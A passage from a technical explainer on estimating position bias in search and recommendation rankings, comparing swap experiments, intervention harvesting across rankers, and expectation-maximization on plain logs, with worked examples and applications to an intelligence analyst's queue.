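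Each comparison also uses only searches that returned enough professionals to fill both ranks. Demsyn-Jones points out that customers with shorter lists may behave differently, for instance because each professional has fewer competitors. This creates a small problem when he multiplies the ratios, because nearly every search can provide data on ranks 1 and 2, but only searches with at least eleven results can provide data on ranks 10 and 11. If people read long lists differently from short ones, the product mixes behavior from different groups. An experimenter with enough traffic could avoid this by calculating every ratio from lists long enough to contain all the ranks in the chain.

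#### Cost and results

The share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower, in relative terms, in the half of traffic with swaps than in the untouched half. If the swaps had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). The share of visitors who reached a match, where the professional also wanted the job, was 0.46% lower (p = 0.14). The figures for contacts are roughly compatible with anything from no harm to a loss of 1%.

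This average hides differences between the swaps. Only one in eleven searches in the programme was due to have its first two professionals swapped, which Demsyn-Jones singles out as the most disruptive change. If that swap caused all of the measured loss, contacts in those searches fell by about 5%.

The resulting curve was flatter than the one Thumbtack had been using, which came from old logs without randomization. The old curve exaggerated the effect of position, so the company had been giving professionals low in the list too much credit for each contact and those at the top too little. This happened even though the logs dated from a time when the ranker was primitive and its order was less closely tied to quality, which might have made position and quality easier to separate.

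Measured examination fell sharply over the first few ranks and then levelled off, dropping only slightly between ranks 11 and 19. Rank 10, at the bottom of the first page, came out a little above rank 9. The raw contact rates showed the same rise at the foot of each page. The swap shows that position caused the rise at rank 10, because the same professionals did slightly better in tenth place than in ninth. Perhaps people pause there before deciding whether to turn the page. Fitting a smooth, always falling curve to such data will remove this rise.

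Layout matters even more when a page has several columns. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) points out that in a grid, the chance of examination can depend on both row and column. Two items with consecutive rank numbers may be at opposite edges of the screen, and the ratio of their examination probabilities could be well above one. Thumbtack measured a separate curve for each of several interfaces, including a panel that shows three professionals side by side after a customer's first contact.

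Thumbtack used the curve in its next two successful rankers. One corrected each professional's past contact rate for the ranks at which customers had seen that professional. In a randomized comparison, it raised the share of visitors who made a contact by 1.6% (p = 0.01). The other weighted the training data by examination probability and added a further 0.7% (p = 0.08). Both rankers also contained unrelated improvements, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the curve. But the gains were larger than the estimated loss from the swaps, and they continued after the experiment ended. Thumbtack computed the curve directly from its search logs, with little of the extra record-keeping that Joachims and colleagues had counted as a drawback of randomization.

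### Choosing between the two designs

The designs differ most in what they do to the best item. Every first-rank swap pushes the top item down and puts something less relevant in its place, and the damage grows with k. An adjacent-pair swap disturbs rank 1 only when it measures rank 2. If each swap happens half the time, the share of clicks lost in the five-rank example is:

| Rank to be measured | Swap with the rank above | Swap with rank 1 |
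|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 13.5% |

When traffic is divided equally among measurements of the four lower ranks, swapping adjacent results reduces clicks by an average of 0.8%, compared with 7.1% for swaps with the first rank. Swapping ranks 1 and 5 reduces clicks almost as much as shuffling the whole list.

For an intelligence agency, the average loss matters less than what happens to a single important item. Suppose the ranker correctly puts a warning first. Analysts miss it in 30% of list views if an experiment moves it to second place, and in 70% if an experiment moves it to fifth.

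First-rank swaps yield more clicks at low ranks because they place the ranker's top item there, and it draws more clicks than the items that normally appear at those ranks. At rank 5 in the example, the item moved from first place draws a click in 15% of list views, while the two items of an adjacent pair average 4.5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RandPair may need to run longer because its pairs appear in less visible positions, and they leave the comparison of traffic requirements to future work.

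Agarwal and colleagues used first-rank swaps as their benchmark on arXiv but found even these statistically inefficient. They also compared the two ways of calculating the curve on simulated logs in which two rankers placed the same items at different ranks. Multiplying adjacent ratios typically gave smaller errors than comparing each rank directly with the first. But similar rankers tend to disagree by only a place or two, so such logs contain many moves between neighbouring ranks and few between rank 1 and rank 10. In a swap experiment, the experimenter chooses how many swaps of each kind to make, so the simulation does not show which design is more accurate there.

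#### How errors build up

Swapping each rank with the first gives every rank its own estimate, so a bad measurement at rank 3 does not affect the estimate for rank 10. Adjacent swaps give ratios between neighbouring ranks that are multiplied together, so an error in any ratio carries over to every rank below it.

Chance errors in the ratios partly cancel when the ratios are multiplied. If every ratio has an independent standard error of 5%, the error of the product grows with the square root of the number of ratios, to about 10% at rank 5 and 16% at rank 11. In practice it grows faster because lower ranks get fewer clicks, which makes their ratios less certain. Errors in a consistent direction are more serious because they don't cancel. If each ratio is 2% too low, the estimate is 18% too low at rank 11 and 55% too low at rank 41.

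Such errors arise when the position-based model is wrong. Suppose that people read the five-rank list from the top and stop at their first click. The share who reach rank 5 then depends on how good the first four items are. In production order it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 17%. The experiments would give the following curves, if the first-rank swap compares the top item's click rates in its two places:

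| Rank | People who reach it, production order | Adjacent swaps, multiplied | Swap with rank 1 | Shuffle of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All three experiments make the estimated examination curve too flat, because weaker items higher up keep more people reading. Adjacent swaps are the most accurate at every rank because they change the least about what people have seen before reaching it. Their error still builds up, from 11% at rank 2 to 43% at rank 5.

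The table implies that if Google's users had read in this way, the shuffle would have given a visibly flatter curve than the swaps at ranks 2 and 3. The close agreement therefore counts against strong behaviour of this kind in email and file search. But people who search their own email or files are presumably looking for one particular item. When they find it and stop, they miss nothing they would have clicked, so the position-based model fits their clicks easily. An analyst's queue may hold several items worth opening, so the agreement at Google is weak evidence that the model would hold there.

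Thumbtack's swap of ranks 11 and 19 suggests a compromise for long queues. Joachims and colleagues had already noted that the landmark need not be rank 1, and that an experimenter can measure a few well-chosen ranks and interpolate between them. For example, one could swap ranks 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 16 and 32. This chain reaches rank 32 with five ratios instead of the 31 needed with adjacent swaps, and only its first swap moves the top item. With the same 5% error in each ratio, the random error at rank 32 would be about 11% instead of 28%. The longer swaps would move items further than RandPair does, but the longest would be deep in the queue, where few people look and the ranker scores items similarly.

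## Harvesting interventions from rankers that disagree

Search companies test new rankers against the old one on live traffic and replace the production ranker from time to time, so their logs contain lists ordered by different rankers. When two rankers place an item at different ranks, some users see it at one rank and some at the other, much as they would in a swap experiment. Agarwal and colleagues worked out when these differences are as informative as deliberate swaps, and they call the technique intervention harvesting. It doesn't require making anyone's results worse on purpose, and the company may already have the clicks it needs.

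### When a disagreement works like a swap

The choice of ranker must be independent of the query, which Agarwal and colleagues define broadly to include the user and the items that user would find relevant. An A/B test meets this condition because it assigns users or queries to rankers at random. A company would break it by sending difficult queries to its newest ranker, or by letting users choose their ranker. Clicks under the two rankers would then differ partly because the queries differed, and the experimenter would mistake that difference for an effect of rank. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims, 2018), a shorter account of the same method, calls the condition "mild but crucial".

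If it holds, the experimenter can sort the logged items into interventional sets. The set for ranks k and k' contains every query-item pair that one ranker would place at k and another at k':

S(k, k') = {(q, d) : for query q, some ranker places item d at rank k and another places it at rank k'}

For each of these pairs, the random assignment of the query to a ranker determined whether the user saw the item at rank k or k'. An item that every ranker puts at the same rank belongs to no set and doesn't contribute to the estimate.

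The method works even if each query occurs only once, because it requires only that a different random draw would have put the item at the other rank. It can therefore be used for private email, or for a report that only one analyst receives. But the experimenter must know where the other ranker would have put the item, which a log of only the lists users saw doesn't show. That means running every ranker on every query, or saving the rankers and their inputs to reconstruct the missing order later.

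### Weighting the clicks so that relevance cancels

Rankers in an A/B test often get unequal shares of traffic, and this distorts a simple count. Suppose ranker A handles 800 queries and ranker B handles 200. Each query has an item X with relevance 0.5 and an item Y with relevance 0.2. Ranker A puts X first and Y third, and ranker B does the reverse. As in the five-rank example, people always examine rank 1 and examine rank 3 half the time, so the true ratio is 0.5. The expected clicks are:

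| Rank | Item | Ranker | Queries | Click probability | Clicks | Clicks divided by queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | A | 800 | 0.50 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Y | B | 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | X | B | 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Y | A | 800 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.10 |

Rank 1 gets 440 clicks in 1,000 list views, a rate of 0.44, and rank 3 gets 130, a rate of 0.13. The ratio of rank 3's rate to rank 1's is 0.30, well below the true 0.5. Both items appear at both ranks, but the better one is at rank 1 in 80% of views and at rank 3 in only 20%, which lowers the ratio.

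The remedy is to divide each item's clicks at a rank by the number of queries sent to rankers that place it there. A click on X counts as 1/800 at rank 1 and 1/200 at rank 3. The weighted clicks sum to 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 at rank 1 and 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 at rank 3. Their ratio is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, which matches the true ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues write the divisor as a weight:

w(q, d, k) = the sum of n_i over all rankers i that place item d at rank k for query q

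where n_i is the number of queries that ranker i handled. If a third ranker handled 500 queries and also put X first, each click on X at rank 1 would count 1/1,300.

To see why relevance cancels in general, take one query-item pair in the set, with relevance γ, and let N be the total number of queries. The query goes to a ranker that places the item at rank k with probability w/N. The user then clicks with probability θ_k · γ, and the click counts 1/w. The expected contribution to the weighted clicks at rank k is therefore

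(w / N) × θ_k γ × (1 / w) = θ_k γ / N

At rank k' the weight is different, but it cancels in the same way and leaves θ_k' γ / N. Summing over the whole set gives θ_k and θ_k' multiplied by the same total, so the ratio of the two sums is θ_k / θ_k'. The first factor depends on the independence condition. If queries with highly relevant items were more likely to reach one of the rankers, the probability for those items would no longer be w/N, and the weight would not cancel.

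### From pairs of ranks to a curve

Each interventional set gives the ratio of examination probabilities at two ranks. Agarwal and colleagues describe three ways to turn these ratios into a curve relative to rank 1. PivotOne copies the first-rank swap by taking the items that some ranker put first and another put at rank k, and dividing their weighted clicks at k by those at rank 1. AdjacentChain copies RandPair by taking the ratio for each pair of neighbouring ranks and multiplying these ratios down the list.

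Both discard most of the data. PivotOne ignores an item that moved from rank 4 to rank 7, and so does AdjacentChain.

The third estimator, AllPairs, fits one curve to all the sets at once. For each set it also counts weighted non-clicks, in which each view without a click counts 1/w. Call the weighted clicks at rank k in the set for k and k' C_k, and the weighted non-clicks D_k. AllPairs looks for the examination probabilities θ, and one mean relevance r for each pair of ranks, that make this sum as large as possible:

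Σ over all k ≠ k' of [ C_k · log(θ_k · r_k,k') + D_k · log(1 − θ_k · r_k,k') ]

The product θ_k · r_k,k' is the click rate the model predicts at rank k for items in that set. The sum grows as the predicted rates approach the observed ones, and larger sets have more weight. In the example, the set for ranks 1 and 3 has 0.70 weighted clicks and 1.30 weighted non-clicks at rank 1, and 0.35 and 1.65 at rank 3. The best-fitting click rates are 0.35 at rank 1 and 0.175 at rank 3. The mean relevance r is the same at both ranks, so θ_3 / θ_1 is again 0.5.

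AllPairs does no better than dividing when there is a single set, but it has an advantage when several sets contain information about the same rank. The ratio between ranks 1 and 3, for example, can be estimated directly from items that moved between them, or indirectly from items that moved between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. AllPairs combines these estimates according to how much data each one has. Some sets can be empty, as long as moves between ranks link the whole list. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) states this requirement for a closely related model.

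A list of five ranks has ten pairs of ranks, and each pair gives two click rates. AllPairs fits five examination probabilities and ten average relevances, one per pair, to these twenty rates. It then discards the relevances and divides the examination probabilities by θ_1. Because it uses only the average relevance of each set of documents, it doesn't need a model that predicts the relevance of individual documents, and errors in such a model can't bias the result.

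Ten pairs of ranks give ten ratios, but a curve over five ranks has only four unknown ratios. The extra ratios allow a consistency check that a single swap experiment lacks. If the direct estimate for rank 5 differs from the estimate obtained through intermediate ranks by more than chance would explain, then either examination depends on more than rank or the choice of ranker was not independent of the query.

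### Tests on two search engines

Agarwal and colleagues tested AllPairs on arXiv's full-text search between May and August 2018. Half of the queries went to a first-rank swap experiment, which served as the benchmark. Each of the others went to one of three rankers, chosen at random, and the user saw that ranker's results unaltered. In total, the test collected about 53,000 queries and 25,600 clicks.

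The harvested curve followed the benchmark down to rank 21 and lay mostly inside the benchmark's 95% confidence interval. The harvested curve's own interval was much narrower, although both methods had about the same number of queries. The swap experiment had to divide its queries among 21 ranks, leaving roughly 1,260 lists for each, and each list provided information about only one item, the one the ranker had put first. Harvesting could use about 93% of the documents, because all three rankers gave the same rank to only 7.39%. The benchmark's wide interval also limits the test, since a somewhat wrong harvested curve could still have fallen inside it.

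The three rankers often disagreed, but interleaving experiments confirmed that they were about equally good. This is ideal for harvesting because users get results of similar quality from any of them. Agarwal and colleagues had trained the rankers with different methods and data. A company comparing two versions of the same ranker would usually see less disagreement.

Google Drive's search was a harder case. It shows up to five results while the user types, and the list disappears after one click. In an A/B test over two weeks in April 2018, Google randomly assigned users to the production ranker or a new one and collected 877,689 queries. The two rankers gave identical top fives for 75.26% of these queries. When the lists differed, 74.5% of the results were still at the same rank in both. Only about 6% of the results shown could therefore be used to estimate examination probability.

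That still left about 272,000 query-item pairs, of which 86% had moved between neighbouring ranks. There were 92,343 pairs between ranks 4 and 5, but only 244 between ranks 1 and 5. PivotOne would have had to estimate rank 5 from those 244 alone, which would give it about twelve clicks if users clicked 5% of them.

AllPairs came close to a benchmark from adjacent-pair swaps, while raw click rates were far from it. The swaps had run at a different time and on a different ranker, so Agarwal and colleagues had to assume that the examination curve had stayed the same. A change in the curve would probably have made the two estimates differ, so their closeness supports both the assumption and the method.

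Trust bias would affect the harvested and swap curves alike, so their agreement does not rule it out. The two tests do show that ordinary disagreements between rankers can replace deliberate swaps, at least when lists are short and software assigns the rankers at random.

#### How much disagreement is enough

Agarwal and colleagues ran simulations so that they could vary the conditions. They trained two rankers on samples of a public Yahoo dataset of documents graded by people, then generated clicks from the position-based model with a known curve. AllPairs recovered that curve. AdjacentChain, usually the more accurate of the two simpler estimators, needed at least ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy. It matched AllPairs only when the rankers were so similar that nearly all the moves were between adjacent ranks, and it was never more accurate.

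Accuracy suffered when the rankers were almost identical and also when they were very different. Very different rankers often put an item in the top ten of one list and far below the top ten of the other, and the experiment estimated only the first ten ranks, so it had to discard those items. An agency interested in rank 40 would instead want rankers that disagree enough to move items across a long queue, and it would have to estimate the examination curve over the whole queue to use those items.

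Splitting the traffic unequally between the rankers did little harm when the total stayed the same. Random clicks on irrelevant documents also made little difference, because under the model they too become rarer with rank and so act like slight extra relevance. When examination probability fell steeply with rank, few clicks came from the bottom ranks and the estimates there became unreliable. Those are the ranks where an agency would most want to know what its analysts miss.

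### Rankers used one after another

Most old logs come from a ranker that ran for some months and then its successor, rather than from A/B tests. Nobody assigned queries to these rankers at random, so the independence condition holds only if queries and users stayed much the same. Agarwal and colleagues warn that any such change must be acceptably small, but neither of their live tests harvested clicks from rankers of different periods, so their good results don't extend to this case.

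Suppose that, in the earlier example, ranker A handled its 800 queries in one month and ranker B its 200 in the next, and the relevance of every item halved in between, perhaps because public interest had faded. The weighted clicks at rank 1 are now 0.50 from X under A and 0.10 from Y under B. At rank 3 they are 0.125 from X under B and 0.10 from Y under A. The estimate is 0.225 / 0.60, or 0.375, although the true ratio is still 0.5. If relevance had doubled instead, the estimate would have been 0.67. More data would not correct either estimate.

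The error would vanish if X and Y were equally relevant. Each rank would then hold equally good items in both months, and a general fall in interest would reduce clicks at both ranks in the same proportion. So using two successive rankers of equal quality is fairly safe. But companies usually replace a ranker with a better one, and then the items that move up are on average better than those that move down. In the example, the worse ranker came second. If the better one had come second, the two errors would have been reversed, with an estimate of 0.67 after relevance halved and 0.375 after it doubled.

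An experimenter can reduce the error from changes in the queries, users or page by using only the days just before and after a change of ranker. To check for such changes, the experimenter can also split one ranker's period in two and compare its click rates at each rank between the halves. Since the ranker is the same, any large difference must come from the queries, the users or the page. Small differences don't rule out a change at the moment of the switch, though, because companies often change the page design and the ranker together.

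The danger is probably greater for an intelligence agency than for a search engine. An agency might replace its ranker because of a crisis or after missing a warning, when the incoming reports change and analysts read further down the queue. The harvested curve would then mix data from periods with different reports and different reading habits. The agency could avoid this by randomly assigning a tenth of list views to the old ranker during the first weeks after the switch. Those lists would be no worse than the ones its analysts were using a month earlier.

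### Items that change rank by themselves

On a shopping site, an item's rank can change even if the ranker doesn't, because the item becomes more popular, the item above it sells, or someone lists a new item. Aslanyan and Porwal (2019), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, used these shifts to estimate examination probability on eBay down to rank 500.

They look for items that appeared at two ranks for the same query and drew one click. Suppose the ranks are a and b. If clicks are rare, the chance that the click came at rank a is approximately

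θ_a γ / (θ_a γ + θ_b γ) = θ_a / (θ_a + θ_b)

The item's relevance cancels, so each clicked item provides a comparison between two ranks. The estimator chooses the examination probabilities that make the observed click ranks most likely. Excluding items without a click would normally favour relevant items, but the formula accounts for this because it gives the probability conditional on a click.

The eBay formula has far fewer unknowns than AllPairs. For 500 ranks, it contains only the 500 examination probabilities, while AllPairs fits a mean relevance for each of the 124,750 pairs of ranks. Aslanyan and Porwal reduce the number of unknowns further in a second estimate by fitting the curve at ten ranks, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20, and interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale. About 40,000 query-item pairs from web searches were enough to produce a fairly smooth curve.

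On mobile phones, the rank-by-rank estimate fell sharply near rank 25, recovered at rank 40, fell again around rank 65 and recovered at rank 80. The phone app loads forty results at a time, and Aslanyan and Porwal suggest that people scroll quickly past the end of each batch and pay attention again when a new one appears. The interpolated curve missed the dips because none of its ten fixed ranks fell in the right places.

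#### Why the shifts are not quite random

Items on eBay don't change rank at random. An item may rise because it has become more attractive, in which case it will draw more clicks at the higher rank partly for that reason, and the estimated curve will be too steep. Aslanyan and Porwal try to prevent this by comparing appearances only within the same day, requiring the price to be unchanged, and excluding auctions, whose appeal depends on the current bid and the time left. They also treat two queries as the same only if the keywords, category and other restrictions match. These filters remove the obvious causes, but an item could still rise during the day because shoppers had started to like it.

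The evidence that the curve is right is indirect, because eBay ran no randomized experiment for comparison. The method recovered a known curve from simulated data, but the simulation moved items at random, so it could not reveal the problem. A ranker trained with the estimated curve was better at telling clicked items from unclicked ones shown at the same rank than one trained on uncorrected clicks. The improvement was 2.4% to 6.8% at the five ranks tested from 1 to 16, but at rank 32 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. As with the smoothed curve on arXiv, this shows that the estimate was useful for training, but even a rough curve can be useful for that.

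The assumption that clicks are rare also restricts the method. An item with relevance 0.5 might appear once at a rank everyone examines and once at a rank half of people examine. Among the cases with exactly one click, the lower rank gets one click for every three at the upper rank, so the estimated ratio is 0.33 when the true ratio is 0.5. With a relevance of 0.05, the estimate is 0.49. Shoppers click few of the items they see, but analysts may open a large share of the alerts they examine, in which case the formula would understate how often they examine the lower ranks.

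If the same items appear many times at both ranks, Aslanyan and Porwal recommend dividing the click rates directly, which doesn't depend on clicks being rare. The lack of random assignment is harder to fix. An alert may slide down an agency's queue as newer ones arrive, and it becomes less urgent as it ages. Age would then lower both its rank and its relevance, so an estimate from such movements would show examination probability falling too steeply with rank. Keeping only movements within an hour might help, but it would discard most of them.

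### One ranker that varies its own order

Many recommendation services use a single ranker that deliberately varies its results to learn about items it has rarely shown. Ruffini, Bellini and colleagues (2022) harvest this variation at Amazon Music in *Modeling Position Bias Ranking for Streaming Media Services*. The Amazon Music home page shows rows of songs, albums and playlists, with only two or three items in each row visible until the user swipes.

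They argue that keeping several rankers in service is expensive and that rankers that disagree are seldom equally good, so some users get worse results. A single randomized ranker avoids that expense and adds no harm beyond what the service has already accepted. The method replaces the rankers' shares of traffic with the single ranker's probability of placing each item at each rank. If the ranker had an 80% chance of placing X first and a 20% chance of placing it third, a click on X is weighted by 1/0.8 at rank 1 and by 1/0.2 at rank 3. The rest of the calculation is the same as in AllPairs.

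Ruffini and colleagues compared several estimates on eight rows of the home page. Their curve differed from the pair-swap curve by an average of 0.07 at each rank. The curve from ordinary intervention harvesting differed from the swap curve by 0.32, but this was probably not a fair test of that method. They followed the set-up of a simulation in which the "two rankers" were two arms of a swap experiment, one swapping pairs that began at even ranks and the other pairs that began at odd ranks. Each arm still reordered items at random, while ordinary harvesting assumes that a ranker always gives the same order for a query.

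The favourable result also needs some caution because the two closely matching curves came from the same logs, which Amazon had collected with the swaps switched on. Their agreement shows that the two calculations give similar answers from similar data. It is weaker evidence of how well the new method would work with only the ranker's own variation, which may seldom move an item far.

At Amazon Music, listening time fell by 2.7% and the click rate by 2.11% in the traffic that received swaps, compared with the same ranker without them. A ranker that corrected for the estimated curve increased listening time by 12.21% and clicks by 6.99% over one that did not. Both gains are much larger than the losses, so even a service that had to use swaps would quickly make up for the lost listening and clicks.

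The method depends on accurate placement probabilities. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation for Learning to Rank with Business Rules* explains that these can take a lot of computation to obtain, because when a ranker's scoring is random, it may be necessary to generate many lists and count how often an item lands at each rank. The alternative is to add a known randomization scheme to the output of a fixed ranker. The experimenter can specify a table of each item's probability of appearing at each rank, break the table down into a mixture of complete orders, and draw one order for each list view.

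Di Benedetto, Buchholz and colleagues note in *Contextual Position Bias Estimation Using a Single Stochastic Logging Policy* that the probabilities can also be wrong because a promotion rule may rearrange the list after the ranker has recorded them. An agency's queue could easily contain such a rule, such as one that moves anything from a particular source to the top. The agency would have to include the rule in the calculation or leave out the affected lists.

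### Recent uses

In work from 2025 and 2026, harvesting appears more often as background than as the subject of new tests. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) uses the overlap between two rankers to compare their performance with less noise. It gives little weight to list views in which the rankers behave alike, for much the same reason that AllPairs can't use identical lists. But it requires examination probabilities that have already been estimated.

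*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) compares its method with a version of harvesting in simulations with a million search sessions. That version, from *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018), lets the examination curve vary with the user and the query. It produced a worse ranker than the 2025 paper's method, even with many extra interventions in the simulated lists, because its click weights varied too much. However, the comparison measures the quality of the final ranker, which can be noisy because of the way a method uses its curve.

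Amazon researchers have become less confident that a service will have an accurate curve at all. In *Generalized Position-Based Model*, Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026) call estimating position bias a known challenge. They cite AllPairs among the intervention methods that may harm users too much, and the eBay estimator among the offline methods that are often too inaccurate. The criticism of AllPairs seems harsh for an A/B test that a company would have run anyway, but it is fair if the company has to keep a second, weaker ranker in service just to measure examination.

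Knyazev and colleagues study how to predict a new ranker's clicks from old logs. In their simulations, the standard method was the most accurate when it used the true examination curve, but it became less accurate as they distorted that curve. Their own method therefore gives less weight to ranks where the curve may be badly wrong. It needs an estimate of the largest likely error at each rank, though it still worked when that estimate was moderately wrong. An agency harvesting its own logs could roughly estimate this error by resampling the list views, as the arXiv test did for its confidence intervals. Resampling captures only chance error, so the estimate would be too small if the analysts or their material had changed between rankers.

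## Estimates from logs without any randomization

An organisation with one ranker that never varies its order cannot harvest interventions, because each item stays at one rank. It may also be unwilling to run swaps. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, a study from Viator, which sells tours and other travel experiences, reports that live experiments are often scarce and planned months in advance, and that managers can resist giving up traffic for them. An intelligence agency would also worry about moving a warning down the queue. Ordinary logs already exist and cover every rank, and the organisation can use them to refit the examination curve whenever habits change.

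*Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (Barbany Mayor, Di Benedetto and colleagues at Amazon Music, 2021) reviewed several methods and found that only two, raw click rates and expectation-maximization, could use a log from a single ranker whose workings are unknown. Raw click rates mix relevance with examination, so only expectation-maximization might separate them.

### Guess, refit, repeat

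Expectation-maximization (EM) is a general way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is whether the person examined each item. In its standard form the method has four steps:

1. Guess an examination probability θ_k for every rank and a relevance γ for every item.
2. For each item shown, use these guesses to calculate how likely it is that the person examined it, and how likely it is that the item was relevant. If the person clicked, both probabilities are 1.
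3. Set each θ_k to the average probability of examination over everything shown at rank k. Set each γ to the average probability of relevance over every showing of that item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 needs some algebra when there was no click, because the person may have overlooked the item or examined and rejected it. Under the position-based model the two probabilities are

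P(examined, given no click) = θ_k (1 − γ) / (1 − θ_k γ)

P(relevant, given no click) = γ (1 − θ_k) / (1 − θ_k γ)

Suppose both guesses for rank 5 of the five-rank example are 0.5. If the item there is not clicked, the probability that it was examined is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. People click that item in 3% of list views, so the new θ_5 is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 1/3, or about 0.35. The next round uses this value as its starting guess.

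The standard form needs the same item to appear many times for the same query, and at more than one rank. This rarely happens in private email. Wang and colleagues therefore changed step 3. In their version, called regression-based EM, they train a set of decision trees to predict relevance from the query and email features that the ranker already uses. The trees can then learn from similar emails in other people's searches.

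Wang and colleagues fitted it to Google's email and file storage logs from April 2017, with about four million searches a week for each service. On both services, the EM curve came much closer to the RandPair curve than raw click rates did. It also did better than a simpler model that treats rank as one more feature for predicting clicks. On email, a ranker trained with the EM curve improved mean reciprocal rank by 1.95% over one with no correction, compared with 2.14% for the RandPair curve. On file storage, neither curve made much difference.

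The simpler model predicted clicks in file storage search slightly better than EM did, even though its examination curve was worse. Its relevance scores also ranked results 3.10% worse than those of a model that ignored position. Without a swap experiment, an operator would probably have compared the two models by how well they predicted clicks and chosen the wrong one.

Regression-based EM did worse a year later, when Agarwal and colleagues ran it on the same Google Drive log that they used to test AllPairs. They found its curve "substantially off" the swap benchmark, and only the raw click rates were further away. The benchmark is probably sound, because AllPairs came close to it. The researchers probably didn't misapply the method either, since Wang, who had led the work on it, was one of them.

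The two file storage tests seem to involve similar services, so an operator can't assume that EM will work on one service because it worked on a similar one. Agarwal and colleagues object that EM needs an accurate relevance model, which is as hard to build as a good ranker, and that an inaccurate one can bias the examination curve. Barbany Mayor and colleagues add that EM may converge to a suboptimal solution.

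### When the clicks cannot decide

The best available solution may not be unique. A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameters give the same click probabilities.

In the example, a model of the first two ranks is not identifiable if item A always appears first and item B always second. People click B in 28% of list views, because θ_2 is 0.7 and B's relevance is 0.4. Halving θ_2 to 0.35 and doubling B's relevance to 0.8 gives the same click rate and changes nothing at rank 1.

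Showing B at rank 1 some of the time removes this ambiguity. People click it there in 40% of list views, but the altered values predict 80%. Keeping B's relevance at 0.8 would require halving θ_1 as well as θ_2, which would return the ratio θ_2 / θ_1 to 0.7.

EM does not avoid the problem. If the five items of the example never move, the result depends entirely on the initial guesses:

| Rank | True θ_k / θ_1 | Start with every θ at 1 | Start with every γ at 1 | Start with everything at 0.5 |
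|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

All three results reproduce every click rate exactly. EM never changes an initial guess that people examine everything, and it returns the raw click ratios if the initial guess is that every item is relevant.

The close match in the last column is a coincidence. When EM starts from equal guesses, it attributes the fall in clicks equally to examination and relevance, and in this example the two happen to fall at a similar pace. If people examined all five ranks every time and relevance alone caused the same click rates, EM would still estimate examination at rank 5 as 0.24. A curve estimated from logs alone can therefore come close to a benchmark on one service for reasons that don't apply to another.

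### Connecting the ranks

In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how much items must move between ranks for relevance to be estimated from logs. Their condition uses a graph in which each rank is a point, and two points are joined if some item has appeared at both ranks. Relevance is identifiable, up to a common scaling factor, if and only if a path links every pair of points. The data then also determine the relative examination probabilities.

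Suppose that in the five-rank example some items have moved between ranks 1 and 2, some between 2 and 3, and some between 4 and 5, but none between the top three ranks and the bottom two. The log then determines the shape of the curve within each group but not the level of one group relative to the other, because halving θ_4 and θ_5 and doubling the relevance of everything shown there would leave the clicks unchanged. An agency might have such a log if its software put urgent items on a first page and routine ones on a second, and reordered items only within a page.

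Chen and colleagues simulated lists whose ranks fell into two unconnected groups. Three common methods, including regression-based EM, predicted the click probabilities almost perfectly, but the correlation between estimated and true relevance was only 0.58 for EM and at most 0.83 for the others. Because the predicted click probabilities were right, the errors in relevance imply errors in the examination probabilities too. They tested one of the methods with different amounts of data, and more clicks did not help.

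One swap between the two groups raised the correlation to at least 0.98 for all three methods. In general, a log with K unconnected groups needs only K − 1 swaps, far fewer than randomizing traffic involves, but each swap must supply enough clicks to measure a ratio. A search engine can repeat the same swap thousands of times for a popular query. An agency can't do this with a report that one analyst reads once, so it would have to swap many different reports and pool the results, which amounts to an ordinary swap experiment between two ranks.

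To choose the swap that needs the fewest list views, Chen and colleagues minimise this quantity:

1 / (click rate at the old rank) + 1 / (click rate at the new rank) − 2

For linking the two groups in the example, the formula gives 13 if the third item moves to rank 4, but 5 if the top item moves there. Moving the top item would therefore need only about 40% as many list views. But the formula ignores the harm to the user, and the top item is the last one an agency would want to move down the queue.

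If swaps are impossible, Chen and colleagues suggest assuming that two similar ranks have the same examination probability. In the example, setting θ_4 equal to θ_3 connects the groups but gives 0.5 and 0.375 for ranks 4 and 5, when the true values are 0.4 and 0.3. The error is 25% at both ranks, and it would have been larger if the assumption had equated ranks further apart. The clicks cannot show whether the two ranks have the same examination probability.

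Connections are harder to find when examination depends on more than rank. Barbany Mayor and colleagues extended EM to let the curve vary with context, because people may read further on a computer than on a phone, or when their query is broad. Each combination of rank and context needs its own point. In a large real search log, Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 combinations of rank and type of result, which formed 2,900 unconnected groups. They also added artificial contexts to two public datasets. The ranks were connected without contexts, but 20 contexts were enough to break the connection in one dataset and 200 in the other. An agency that wanted a separate curve for each analyst, shift and type of report would face the same problem.

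### Similar items in place of swaps

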